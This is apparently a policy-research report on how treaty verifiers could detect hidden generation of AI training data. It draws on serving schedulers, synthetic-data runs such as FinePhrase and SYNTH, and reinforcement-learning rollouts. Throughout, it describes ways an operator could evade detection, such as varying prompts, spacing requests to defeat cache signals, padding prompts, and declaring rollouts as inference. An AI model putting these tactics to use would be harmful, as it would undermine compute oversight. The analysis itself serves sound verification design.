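On one day of the trace, Microsoft received 1.4 million interactive and 0.2 million non-interactive requests, so one request in eight was non-interactive. On another day, it received 1.4 million and 0.4 million, so the share was more than one in five. Non-interactive work's share of computing could be quite different from its share of requests.

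Nixon and colleagues found that interactive requests on Chutes rose and fell each day, while non-interactive requests arrived at a lower, steady rate all week. The operator can choose when to run non-interactive requests before their deadline, so the work may not run as steadily as it arrives.

SageServe makes that choice as follows:

1. Interactive requests go straight to a server. Non-interactive ones wait in a central queue.
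2. Each group of servers measures how much of its working memory is in use, not counting the memory that holds the model.
3. When that figure falls below 60%, the queue releases one waiting request to the group. Below 50%, it releases two.
4. On the server, a non-interactive request runs only if no interactive request is waiting.
5. Once a non-interactive request has waited ten hours, it gets the same priority as an interactive one, so that it finishes before its deadline.

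Jaiswal and colleagues compared a simpler form of this sharing with the usual practice of keeping separate servers for each class. In a simulation using one day of the trace, sharing needed 52 fewer instance-hours, where an instance is one running copy of a model. The study's headline saving of up to 25% came from forecasting demand and adjusting the number of copies ahead of time, and was measured against a scheduler that already shared servers. All these results come from simulation, though the simulator's timings were within 3% of real ones.

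In this design, a verifier reading the scheduler log can reliably treat a low-priority request as non-interactive, but can't assume that a high-priority request is interactive, because any request that has waited ten hours is promoted. An operator trying to hide a data-generation job could give it high priority from the start, at the risk of slowing customers, or leave it in the queue among the document summaries.

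### Filling the gaps on a single processor

SageServe decides which server gets a waiting request. Three other systems manage the next stage, when batch and interactive work share the same processors (co-location). Co-location can delay customers because a request that arrives during a long batch step has to wait for the step to finish. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, a large batch could delay an interactive request by 970 milliseconds.

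ConServe handles this by predicting how long each step will take. If *P* is the number of tokens the processor will compute in the step and *C* is the number already in the key-value cache, then

time = k₁P + k₂P(P + C) + k₃P + k₄(P + C) + k₅

The first term covers ordinary arithmetic. The second covers attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This term grows quickly when conversations are long. The other terms cover communication between processors, memory reads and fixed overheads. The five constants come from 20 minutes of measurements on the operator's own machines, and the predictions were within 4% of real times.

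Reading 2,048 prompt tokens took 51 milliseconds for a new request and 124 milliseconds for one that already had 40,000 tokens in its cache. A scheduler that added the same number of tokens to every step, regardless of cache size, would sometimes exceed a 100-millisecond limit.

ConServe then runs through the following cycle:

1. At each step, it first includes every interactive request that is waiting.
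2. It adds batch requests until the predicted time reaches the limit.
3. If a customer's request arrives during a step and would have to wait too long, the scheduler sets a flag. The processors check the flag every four layers of the network, drop the batch requests and finish the step with the interactive ones alone. This takes at most 13 milliseconds.
4. While batch requests run, ConServe copies their cache to the host machine's memory, a few tokens at a time. If customers need the space, it can discard the copy on the processor at once and bring the other back later, so it doesn't have to repeat the work.

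Qiao and colleagues tested ConServe on a server with eight H100 processors, using ten minutes of the campus traffic. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four of the processors, ConServe processed 1,553 tokens of batch work a second while also serving customers, 78% of the rate the server reached when it never interrupted a batch request. Averaged over their tests, ConServe's batch throughput was 2.2 times that of the best existing systems, and its slowest customer responses were 2.9 times faster.

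Batch work still slowed responses to customers. In a test where the batch job summarised news articles, the wait for the first token among the slowest 1% of requests barely changed, from 1.00 to 1.04 seconds, but the longest gaps between later tokens grew from 104 to 194 milliseconds. An ordinary user could measure a change that large with a timing program, although they would learn only that the server was busy with something else.

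HyGen works similarly but lets the operator choose how much slowdown to accept, for example 5%. It runs trials to find the longest step that stays within that allowance, then fills each step with batch requests up to the limit. Sun and colleagues tested it on small servers with an hour of real Azure traffic. Total throughput was up to 3.87 times that of a server handling only interactive requests, and up to 84.3% of that of a batch-only server.

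HyGen also reorders the batch queue so that requests with the same opening run together and can share a prefix cache. In a simulation with multiple-choice test questions, this raised batch throughput by up to four times. Data-generation jobs whose prompts share a fixed opening would therefore fit particularly well into the gaps in customer traffic.

Of the three, only Valve has run in production. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Valve*, describe a system from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Peking University that had managed about 8,050 processors and had been in use for more than three months. ConServe and HyGen put both kinds of request through one copy of one model. Valve can run two separate programs with different models on the same processor, and it switches between them:

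1. Valve watches for the moment when the customer-facing program sends work to the processor.
2. It then disables the batch program's channel, the path through which a program submits work. The processor saves the half-finished calculation and stops it within a millisecond.
3. When the customer-facing program goes quiet, Valve waits for twice the longest pause it has seen between two decode steps. This keeps the batch program from starting up in the tiny gaps within a single answer, so it interrupts each customer request at most once.
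4. If customers need more memory, Valve pauses the batch program, takes some of its cache and later has it recompute whatever it lost.

Over one week, the processors spent an average of 34.6% of their time on batch work they would otherwise not have done. The output matched that of 2,170 processors running only batch work, or about 27% of the fleet. To measure the effect on customers, Liu, Liu and colleagues replayed ten pairs of real workloads on a test cluster. The wait for the first token rose by less than 5% and the time for each later token by less than 2%, changes a user would struggle to notice amid the normal variation.

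| System | Evidence | Batch work gained | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageServe | Simulation on a week of Microsoft traffic | 52 instance-hours saved in a day by sharing servers | Little change in the slowest responses |
| ConServe | Eight processors, replayed campus traffic | 78% of the rate without interruptions (70-billion-parameter model) | Slowest token gaps up from 104 to 194 ms in one test |
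| HyGen | Small servers, replayed Azure traffic | Total throughput up to 3.87 times interactive-only | Operator sets the limit |
| Valve | About 8,050 processors in production | Equivalent to 2,170 processors | Under 5% on the first token, under 2% on later ones (test cluster) |

Liu, Liu and colleagues count data curation, the scoring of answers and the rollouts used in post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour) among the uses of inference. Their high-priority class includes both customer requests and post-training steps that can't wait. So at a company that develops its own models, the split between online and offline work doesn't match the split between customer serving and training. An inspector who checked only the low-priority jobs could miss the training jobs that matter most.

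### How much text fits in the gaps

The rough calculation below estimates how much text a single site could generate this way. Its inputs are all invented, but the comparisons use published results.

Suppose a site has 1,000 servers with four H100 processors each, all running a 70-billion-parameter model. Each server generates 2,000 tokens a second when it runs only batch work with short prompts. Customers use 60% of that capacity for eight busy hours, 40% for eight moderate hours and 15% for eight quiet ones. The operator adds batch work until each server reaches 80% of its full speed, slightly less than HyGen's best result.

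| Hours | Used by customers | Left for batch work | Equivalent hours at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 busy | 60% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 8 middling | 40% | 40% | 3.2 |
| 8 quiet | 15% | 65% | 5.2 |
| Whole day | 38% on average | 42% on average | 10.0 |

Each server gets ten hours of full-speed batch work a day. At 2,000 tokens a second, that is 72 million tokens per server, or 72 billion for the site. Chutes generated about 7 billion tokens on an average day in its year of traffic, so batch work in the gaps at this one site would produce roughly ten times as much text as the whole platform.

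By the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a 70-billion-parameter model through 2.4 trillion tokens. The site would generate that many tokens in 33 days using only the capacity that interactive customers leave idle. A selected set of 24 billion tokens would take eight hours, or a little over three days if the operator kept only one answer in ten.

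Valve's result in production was 27% of the fleet's capacity, compared with 42% in the table. At 27%, the site would get 47 billion tokens a day, and the full 2.4 trillion would take 51 days instead of 33. The load curve and the scheduler therefore change this estimate by less than a factor of two.

Prompt length matters far more. ConServe's 1,553 tokens a second includes the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote. The batch tasks were mostly summaries and questions about long documents. If each task supplied the same number of requests, the model read about 15,800 tokens for every 300 it wrote, so each server wrote only about 29 tokens a second. A thousand of these servers running all day would write 2.5 billion tokens, and would take more than two and a half years to write the 2.4 trillion. A verifier who relies on published throughput figures without knowing the mix of prompts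 and answers could therefore overestimate how much training text a site could write by a factor of more than fifty.

### A queue full of lawful work

A provider checking its tenants could reasonably start by filtering the batch queue by output-to-input ratio. Most of the uses that the four companies name produce little text, such as classification, which returns a label, and embedding, which returns no text. Jobs that write long answers from short prompts would stand out, and the provider could read a sample of their prompts.

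The filter still catches plenty of innocent work. A shop that wants 200,000 product descriptions sends short prompts and gets longer answers, just like someone generating training text. The filter also misses jobs whose outputs are short but still useful for training. A developer might have a model grade millions of web pages and keep the best for a training set, which would look the same in the queue as classifying a large dataset. The ordinary meaning of Google's phrase "data pre-processing" could cover this grading.

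Most bulk work is lawful, so treating use of the batch service as grounds for suspicion would mostly produce false alarms. The batch queue is more useful for asking customers what their jobs are for, because the provider can identify the account and see the whole job. An evader who expects those questions will pay the interactive price instead, so the check would catch careless customers and those who believed their use was allowed.

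### When the quiet hours disappear

An operator who owns the hardware is a harder case because it decides when each batch request runs, so the timing doesn't reflect customer behavior that a verifier could test for. Batch work runs most when customer traffic is lowest, and a data-generation job in the same queue would follow the same pattern without the operator having to disguise anything.

Co-location also makes extra work harder to detect. Without batch work, servers at the invented site above would drop from 60% busy in the afternoon to 15% at night, so a verifier who knew that customer traffic had fallen could notice a large extra job running at night. With batch work in the gaps, the servers are 80% busy around the clock. An operator could give a tenth of the batch capacity to its own data-generation job, writing 7.2 billion tokens a day, and the servers would still be 80% busy. It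 would lose the half-price revenue from the batch customers it displaced, but if the queue was short, it would lose only some electricity.

Tencent adopted Valve to save the cost of some 2,170 processors, and any operator with similar costs has the same reason to adopt it. A flat load curve will therefore become normal at honest sites, and a verifier can't treat it as a sign of evasion.

The remaining option is to check declared work against processor hours, as Scher and Thiergart propose for hidden training. For batch work, the verifier could also require a list of customers with the number of tokens generated for each, and contact some of them to confirm the figures. An operator could still evade this check by having a friendly company place the order.

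The verifier could also ask for batch work to run on separate machines. Jaiswal et al. and Sun et al. both describe separation as common practice in 2025, so many operators would only have to keep their existing arrangement. A hidden job would then have to run either on the batch machines, where the verifier would concentrate its checks, or on the customer machines, where it would stand out during quiet hours. Separation would require more hardware. By Valve's figures, Tencent would need about 27% more processors to do the same work. Separation would also become less useful over time if agents keep filling the quiet night hours with their own customer requests.

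## Long runs that write training text from fixed prompts

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has published a detailed description of the large run that generated FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind it, and Hugging Face's own account adds the production settings. The company had no reason to hide the run and set it up in the most convenient way, so it shows what an undisguised job of this kind looks like.

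### From web pages to stored text

FinePhrase consists of rewritten web pages. The run went as follows:

1. The team took 339 million pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that Hugging Face had selected for their educational value. The name of the subset, sample-350BT, implies about 350 billion tokens, or roughly 1,030 per page.
2. A script pasted each page into four prompt templates. They asked for a maths word problem with its solution, a table followed by a question and answer, a list of frequently asked questions, and a step-by-step tutorial.
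3. SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered every prompt. A hundred workers each ran a copy of it on one H100 processor, using the serving program vLLM.
4. Each worker went through its pages in chunks of 100,000 and uploaded the answers whenever it finished a chunk.

The run produced 1.35 billion answers averaging 359 tokens each. Each processor generated about 9,200 tokens a second, so the job took 612 processor-days, or about 14,700 processor-hours. That would cost about $44,000 at the $3 an hour that Hugging Face uses in its cost estimates.

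Part of the speed came from speculative decoding, in which the software uses little compute to guess the next several tokens and the model checks them all in one step. The guesses came from phrases that had appeared in the prompt or in earlier answers. Rewriting suits this method because the answer often repeats wording from the page. With this and the other tuned settings, the model ran 1.75 times as fast as with vLLM's defaults.

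The script capped answers at 2,048 tokens and otherwise used SmolLM2's default sampling settings. Temperature varies between projects. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes rewriting pages at a temperature of 1, Hugging Face ran its speed tests at 0, and an example in NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data Generation* guide uses 0.2. Hugging Face lists how temperature affects text quality as an open question. Because there is no typical setting, a verifier can only look for one that never changes.

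The team discarded very little. The software skipped pages that caused errors, such as malformed ones, and shortened those that were too long. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a similarly light filter that removed answers under about 50 tokens and those far longer than intended. Almost all the text the processors generate in a run like this ends up in the dataset.

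### A small model is enough

Niklaus and colleagues tested rewriting models with 135 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained a new model on each one's output, mixed half and half with ordinary web text, and scored it on twelve standard tests. Increasing the rewriting model's size beyond about a billion parameters brought little or no improvement. The new model averaged 17.2 when trained on FinePhrase's tables mixed with web pages, compared with 13.8 when trained only on DCLM, a well-regarded collection of web text.

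This contradicts REWIRE, an earlier rewriting project, which argued that the job needs a large model. REWIRE used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 24 times as many processor-hours to write less text.

| Dataset | What the model wrote | Generating model | Tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia (2024) | New textbooks, blog posts and stories | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 |
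| SYNTH | New questions and answers based on Wikipedia | Several, two of them fine-tuned for the job | 80 billion | 4,000 |
| REWIRE | Rewritten web pages | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 |
| FinePhrase | Rewritten web pages | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 |

If Niklaus and colleagues are right, a verifier would have much less computing to detect. The earlier estimate that generating text takes about a third of the operations of training on it assumed a generator as large as the model in training. At two operations per parameter per token, SmolLM2 needed about 6 × 10²¹ operations to read all the prompts and write all the answers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on the resulting text would take about 45 times as many. The generation run would fall below the 10²² operations at which the draft treaty begins to require approval even for training. The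 hypothetical site from the previous section, with 4,000 H100 processors, could finish it in under four hours.

The largest model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on rewritten text had only 6.2 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. Rewriting also mostly rearranges what a page already contains, so it does more to increase the supply of good text than to pass on a strong model's abilities. But developers of larger models clearly think rewriting is worthwhile. According to Hugging Face, NVIDIA rewrote around 2 trillion tokens of web text for one of its datasets.

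### What a verifier would notice

A verifier who could read the prompts would immediately recognise the FinePhrase run, because every request opened with one of four instructions, each 42 to 86 words long, followed by a web page.

The shared opening is hard to detect from token counts alone because it makes up only about 5 to 10% of the prompt. A log would show a small and nearly constant number of tokens from the prefix cache. On Chutes, the FinePhrase requests would fall among the many that reused almost nothing from the cache, including those from customers starting new conversations.

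An operator could remove even this trace by putting the page before the instruction. If it then asked for all four versions in a row, the server would read the page once and reuse the stored results three times. The log would show one request with nothing cached and three with nearly everything cached, the same pattern as when a customer pastes in a document and asks four questions about it. Hiding the trace this way would also save about three-quarters of the computation spent on reading.

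Answer length is a weaker sign than one might expect from a job with only four prompts. In a test of 1,000 maths answers, SmolLM2's ranged from 4 to 4,000 tokens, and those from Qwen 3, a model of the same size, ranged from 100 to 2,600. The production cap could be a sign, because answers that reach it all stop at exactly 2,048 tokens, but the operator can vary the cap between requests.

The timing distinguishes this run from customer serving more clearly. Each processor could work on up to 2,048 requests at once. At that limit, each request would get about 4.5 tokens a second, and an average answer would take 80 seconds. Few people would wait that long for such a small model. The request log records these times, and the scheduler log records the batch size. Smaller batches would hide this pattern but, as usual, lower throughput.

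The requests were also independent of each other. Hugging Face ran the four templates as separate jobs, so the same page could appear in up to four requests, each treated as new. Prompts did not grow longer as a customer's do during a conversation.

A run like this should also keep its processors busy for days, which processor counters and power meters would register, but interruptions can break up the load. At full speed, the hundred processors would have finished this job in about six days. It took closer to two weeks because workers failed and restarted and other users needed the cluster. Over two weeks, the run used about 44% of the processors' capacity. Hugging Face describes it as running "on spare compute", much like the batch work that providers fit around their customers. Many data-generation jobs therefore won't show unbroken full load.

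The uploads also left a pattern. At 9,200 tokens a second, a worker finishes a chunk of 100,000 answers in about 65 minutes. At around four bytes a token, the chunk is some 140 megabytes before compression. A network tap would show a large file leaving each worker about once an hour, whereas a chat service sends a constant stream of small replies. An operator can avoid this pattern by keeping the files on disks beside the processors or sending the text out in small pieces.

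All of this depends on having the request log, and no model provider holds one when developers run the model themselves, as those building large training sets often will. Hugging Face ran the job on its own cluster. NVIDIA's guide warns that hosted services often limit how fast a customer can send requests, and suggests that anyone generating a lot of synthetic data run the model themselves.

### Writing new text from short prompts

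The FinePhrase run read about 1.4 trillion tokens, counting each page four times, and wrote 486 billion, an output-to-input ratio of about 0.35. The method in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* rewrote web pages averaging 1,243 tokens as encyclopedia articles averaging 708, a ratio of 0.57. Both ratios are well above the 0.07 on Chutes, but customers who summarise or translate documents also produce ratios like these.

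A job that writes new text from short prompts has a much higher ratio of output to input tokens. Cosmopedia, a 2024 dataset from Hugging Face, is an early example. According to Hugging Face, it has 25 billion tokens across 30 million textbook sections, blog posts and stories, or about 830 tokens each. Assuming the prompts averaged 200 tokens, the model wrote about four tokens for each input token. In a request log, this job would look like the shop ordering 200,000 product descriptions, or like people asking short questions of a model that writes out its reasoning.

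SYNTH lies between rewriting and writing from scratch. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes how the team made it from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model reads a passage and writes a question about it. A second model receives the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes the reasoning and the answer. The team did this a hundred times for every passage, and added other tasks such as arithmetic and creative writing.

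The source passages totaled about 80 million tokens and the finished dataset nearly 80 billion. If the models read three passages of similar length for every question and answer, a hundred rounds would require reading about 24 billion tokens, so the models would write around three tokens for each one they read. The true ratio is probably lower, because some tasks supply up to ten passages at a time.

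A verifier who looks only for high ratios would find Cosmopedia and probably SYNTH but miss FinePhrase, which is six times as large as SYNTH. The operator can also lower the ratio of a job that writes new text by pasting a long reference document into each prompt, though the model must then process the document. This may improve the text by giving the model facts to draw on.

A much smaller job can be worth more than any of these. Hugging Face notes that when developers want worked solutions to hard problems, they use far larger models and care less about volume. It says a few thousand good solutions from a leading model "can be worth more than millions of tokens from a smaller one". Its example configuration runs a trillion-parameter model and handles at most 16 requests at a time. The signs of a long bulk run don't apply to such a job, and its token count would not stand out on a commercial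 platform.

### Varying the prompts

Developers have good reasons to vary their prompts even when no verifier is watching. After making Cosmopedia, Hugging Face advised varying the source material, format and intended audience to cover many topics with few duplicates. *BeyondWeb* (2025) concluded that using several generation strategies is critical for continued gains from synthetic data in training runs of trillions of tokens.

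Niklaus and colleagues found direct evidence that repetitive training text harms the models trained on it. They looked at the first ten characters of 10,000 maths answers from each of several models. Qwen 3's answers had only 40 different openings, and 7,619 of them began identically, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's answers were worse in other ways, as 23% contained no digits and its arithmetic was right 57% of the time, against 79% for Qwen 3. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's answers scored higher, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to the greater variety.

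A verifier who reads the answers can look for repetition, but the developer is already trying to get rid of it. Some remained even with SmolLM2, whose most common opening appeared in 3,235 of the 10,000 answers. However, a company's customer-service replies may also begin alike. Poor answers may be a better clue. One of SmolLM2's consisted of the four words "Areas Where We Service". A paying customer would complain about fragments like that, whereas a developer making a training set can ignore them. This clue disappears if the developer uses a better model.

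The SYNTH team went furthest in varying its prompts. It found that rotating instructions to a single large model still produced a narrow range of phrasings, so it trained a model to write questions. For each question, the software drew six features at random: the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of person asking, the language, the style, and whether the question has a proper answer. A fifth of the questions were meant to elicit a refusal, a correction or a hedge. About a fifth of the dataset is in languages other than English.

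Someone reading a sample of these questions could easily mistake them for customer traffic, because the team designed them to sound as if they came from many kinds of people. The four fixed instructions and single model used in the FinePhrase run are therefore conveniences that a developer can drop, and often wants to.

Some signs remain. Nobody is waiting for the answers, so an operator who wants cheap output will run large batches. The processors still have to do the work, whatever the prompts contain. The job also uses its source material evenly. FinePhrase used each page four times and SYNTH each passage a hundred times, whereas customers use some documents constantly and others never. A verifier with access to the prompts could count how often each passage recurs. The operator could respond cheaply by using some passages more often than others or by collecting more passages.

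### A library that translates its archive

The remaining signs also appear in legitimate work. Suppose a national library wants to translate a century of foreign-language newspapers into English for its readers. It could use the method Hugging Face describes for FineTranslations, which translated more than a trillion tokens from over 500 languages with the same software as FinePhrase. The software splits each document into 512-token pieces and translates them in order, including the previous piece's translation in the prompt for consistency. If a translation is about as long as its original, each request has a little over 1,000 input tokens and about 500 output tokens.

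| Trait | Where a verifier sees it | FinePhrase | SYNTH | The library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | Prompts, if the operator keeps them; faintly in cached-token counts | Four openings | Varied questions | One opening |
| Output-to-input ratio | Request log | About 0.35 | Up to about 3 | About 0.5 |
| Models used | Request log | One | Several | One |
| Linked requests | Request log | None | Question, then answer | Each piece follows the last |
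| Someone waiting | Request times, batch size | No | No | No |
| Load while running | Processor counters, power meters | Full | Probably full | Full |
| Use of each source text | Prompts | Four times | About a hundred times | Once |

On most of these traits, the library is closer to FinePhrase than SYNTH is, so a filter built from the FinePhrase run would flag the library but miss SYNTH.

Two differences between FinePhrase and the library might help tell them apart. First, the library's requests come in sequences, because each piece needs the translation of the one before. But Hugging Face's example code for handling long documents this way is itself a rewriting job, so a developer could adopt the same pattern by changing a few lines. Second, the length of a translation should be a fairly constant proportion of the original's, while the lengths of tables and tutorials vary. In Hugging Face's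 experiments, rewrites ranged from about a quarter of the source's length to one and a half times its length, and length made no meaningful difference to how good the text was for training. An operator can therefore choose rewrites as long as translations without harming the dataset, though longer answers take more computing.

A library that only labels its documents is easier to tell apart from a run that writes training text. If it reads 1,000 tokens and returns a five-token subject heading, its ratio of output to input tokens is 0.005, about seventy times lower than FinePhrase's. But FinePhrase began with a labelling job. Hugging Face selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu using educational scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and a test based on output length would not have flagged that job.

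The verifier could ask the library to show things that a fake archive would lack, such as the original newspapers, a catalogue and readers who use the translations. This would expose an operator who had invented the library, but not one who worked for a real library and kept a copy of the translations for training.

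## Best-of-n, rejection sampling and reinforcement-learning rollouts

The FinePhrase run kept almost everything its model wrote. Developers who want correct solutions to hard problems can't do that, because the model gets many of them wrong. They have it answer each problem several times and keep the answers that pass a check. This takes more computation per token kept and changes the ratio of input tokens processed to output tokens generated.

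### How many attempts it takes

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws *n* answers to one prompt, scores them and keeps the best. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that estimates how good each answer is. In rejection sampling, the developer keeps only the answers that pass a check. The check might run a program against its tests or compare a final answer with a known result.

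Suppose each answer passes with probability *p*, whatever happened to the others. All *n* fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a pass rate *p* of 5%, 16 attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success, and 64 give about 96%. The 64 attempts yield 3.2 passing answers on average, so each kept answer takes an average of 1/*p* = 20 attempts. Stopping at the first success cuts the average number of attempts per problem from 64 to about 19, but the developer then gets at most one answer per problem, and each still takes 20 attempts on average. Best-of-*n* always takes *n* attempts per kept answer.

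By the earlier rough estimate, generating a text takes a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it once. With 20 draws per kept answer, generation takes nearly seven times as many operations as training on the kept answers.

The formula assumes that all problems are equally hard, and it greatly overestimates the share solved when they aren't. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved competitive programming problems on 0.02% of attempts. If every problem had that pass rate, 10,000 attempts would solve 86% of them, but the model solved only 7.1% because it had almost no chance of solving most of them.

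Extra attempts are also wasted if there is no reliable way to tell which one is right. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 attempts at each of a set of maths problems. At least one attempt was correct for 98% of the problems, but choosing an answer by majority vote or with a reward model got only about 41% right. Repeated sampling therefore works best where a program can check the answers.

### The load on the server

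If a developer sends a 500-token problem and asks for 64 answers of 2,000 tokens each, the server writes 128,000 tokens, or 256 for every input token. Customers on Chutes, by contrast, sent about 14 tokens for every one they received. The server needs to read the prompt only once because all 64 answers can share the stored result. This avoids 63 of 64 prompt readings, or about 98%, and leaves the processors doing almost nothing but decode.

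In the request log, the giveaway would be the field for the number of answers per prompt. But a program can get the same 64 answers by sending 64 requests for one answer each, and the log then looks quite different:

| How the developer sends the problem | Requests | Prompt tokens sent | Output tokens per prompt token | Prompt tokens from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request for 64 answers | 1 | 500 | 256 | None logged, though all the answers share one reading |
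| 64 requests close together | 64 | 32,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 64 requests, far enough apart for the cache to expire | 64 | 32,000 | 4 | None |

A 4 to 1 ratio of output to prompt tokens is normal when a customer asks a reasoning model a short question, so no single request looks odd. Spacing the requests out also removes the cache reuse, so the server has to read 31,500 more prompt tokens. This increases the tokens it processes by about a quarter but probably increases the processing time much less, since prefill is fast.

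The operator can even match the customers' average ratio of input to output tokens by padding the prompt with a reference document. This takes much less extra compute than in a job that asks for one answer per prompt, because the server reads the document once for all 64 answers. If the padding brings the prompt to 28,000 tokens, the log shows 14 input tokens for every output token, but the total number of tokens the server processes rises by only about a fifth. The longer context also slows each decode step somewhat. With 98% of its prompt tokens coming from the cache, the job would look much like the coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' records, which reused 96%. An agent's prompts grow from call to call while these stay the same length, but the operator could vary the padding.

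A verifier who can read the prompts could count repeated problems, as with the source passages in SYNTH. The operator can evade a search for exact copies by rewording the problem or adding a random line at the top of the prompt, so the verifier would have to compare meanings.

As with other bulk jobs, the operator can't disguise the speed without losing some throughput, because sending the work through a chat service to make it look normal means running it in smaller batches.

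### Reasoning data made this way

The Chinese company DeepSeek built one of the best-known datasets of this type for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it generated several answers to each prompt with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from an earlier stage of training. It kept only the correct answers, and dropped any that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation.

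The whole set averaged 5,355 tokens a sample and totalled 4.3 billion tokens, less than Chutes generated on an average day. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 processor-hours making it, or ten hours on the 512 processors it used for the rest of the work. This cost about $10,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumes. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on the data, the largest with 70 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the model with 7 billion parameters beat larger models on a maths competition.

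Hugging Face tried to recreate this data and described the job in more detail. It had DeepSeek-R1 write two solutions, and sometimes four, to each of 400,000 maths problems, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per solution. For 55% of the problems, at least one solution was judged correct. With two solutions per problem, that implies about a third of solutions passed, if the problems were equally hard. The share that were actually correct was probably higher, since some reference answers were missing or in a form the checking program couldn't read.

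Each H100 processor produced 15 solutions an hour at first and 25 after a change of software. At the faster rate, the 800,000 solutions would take 32,000 processor-hours, more than twice as many as FinePhrase took, even though they contain at most 12.8 billion tokens against FinePhrase's 486 billion. Token counts alone are therefore a poor measure of how much computing a job like this uses. DeepSeek needed at most about a fifth as much processor time per answer as Hugging Face, so a verifier who used Hugging Face's speed to estimate how much a skilled operator could write would underestimate it by a factor of about five or more.

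Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) drew far more answers per problem for *Nemotron-Math*, an NVIDIA dataset. They ran an open model at three levels of reasoning effort, each with and without the ability to run Python code, and drew eight answers in each of these six modes, or 48 per problem. Across 347,000 problems, this produced 16.7 million answers. The 7.5 million correct ones went into the dataset, so each kept answer took 2.2 draws on average. Without Python, the pass rate rose from 29% at low effort to 55% at high effort.

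That figure leaves out the answers used to choose the problems. The team first drew 16 low-effort answers to each of 826,000 problems and discarded the 479,000 problems that the model solved too easily. With those answers included, the job took at least 3.2 draws per kept answer.

Other projects have used similar numbers. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes generating up to 32 solutions per problem, with more for harder problems, and removing those that didn't reach the expected answer. In *DeepDistill* (2025), three models each answered about 4 million questions four times, producing some 40 million answers. The team used the pass rates to judge how hard each question was and trained only on the strongest model's answers.

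In practice, developers therefore choose problems their model can solve fairly often. At pass rates of a third to a half, they need two or three draws per kept answer, compared with 20 in the example above, and answering each question twice is barely noticeable in customer traffic.

### Rollouts and their share of the computing

Rejection sampling usually produces a dataset that a developer trains on later. In reinforcement learning, sampling and training form a loop:

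1. The model attempts each of a batch of problems several times. Each attempt is a rollout.
2. A checker or reward model scores the rollouts.
3. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring rollouts more likely.
4. The new weights go to the servers that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

DeepSeek's version of step 3, a widely used method called GRPO, compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. If rollout *i* gets the reward r(i), its advantage is

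A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the 15 wrong ones get about −0.26 each. If all 16 fail, there is no difference between them and the trainer learns nothing from the group. With a pass rate of 5%, this happens to 44% of groups of 16 but only 4% of groups of 64. That is one reason to draw so many, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports experiments with 64 per problem.

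DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on 16 rollouts per problem and 32 problems per step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes 5.3 million rollouts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), twelve production jobs generated more than 80 million rollouts, many of them long tasks in which the model used tools.

Rollouts usually take up most of the training time and most of the processors. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements ranging from 70% to more than 90% of the time in each training step. In its own tests, the share was 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer ones. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts use up to 70% of the computing when answers can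 run to 16,000 tokens.

Larger systems put rollouts on their own processors, so their share shows in how the developer divides the hardware. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, and *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training on programming tasks, both give the split:

| Run | Processors for rollouts | Processors for training | Rollout share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlashNext-RL* | 24 | 8 | 75% |
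| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 160 | 64 | 71% |
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion parameters | 56 | 16 | 78% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, maximum for each | 8,576 | 1,920 | 82% |

The true imbalance between inference and training can be even greater, because training processors may sit idle while they wait for rollouts. Olmo 3's training processors spent about 75% of their time waiting, and the team estimates that inference used about 14 times as much computing as training for the smaller model. The team's estimate for the larger model is five times, although the team's own processor counts and waiting time would imply ten.

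The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, but an operator could argue that only step 3 optimises parameters, and so declare the rollouts as inference. By the figures above, that would exclude between half and nine-tenths of the run from the count. The draft would be stronger if it stated that rollouts count as training.

### Changing weights

Gholipour and colleagues list several ways that generating rollouts differs from serving customers. For example, the trainer has the whole batch of problems in advance and can reorder it, and the same problems come back in later rounds. The most useful difference for a verifier is that a rollout server needs new weights after every update or every few updates, while a chat service can run the same weights for months.

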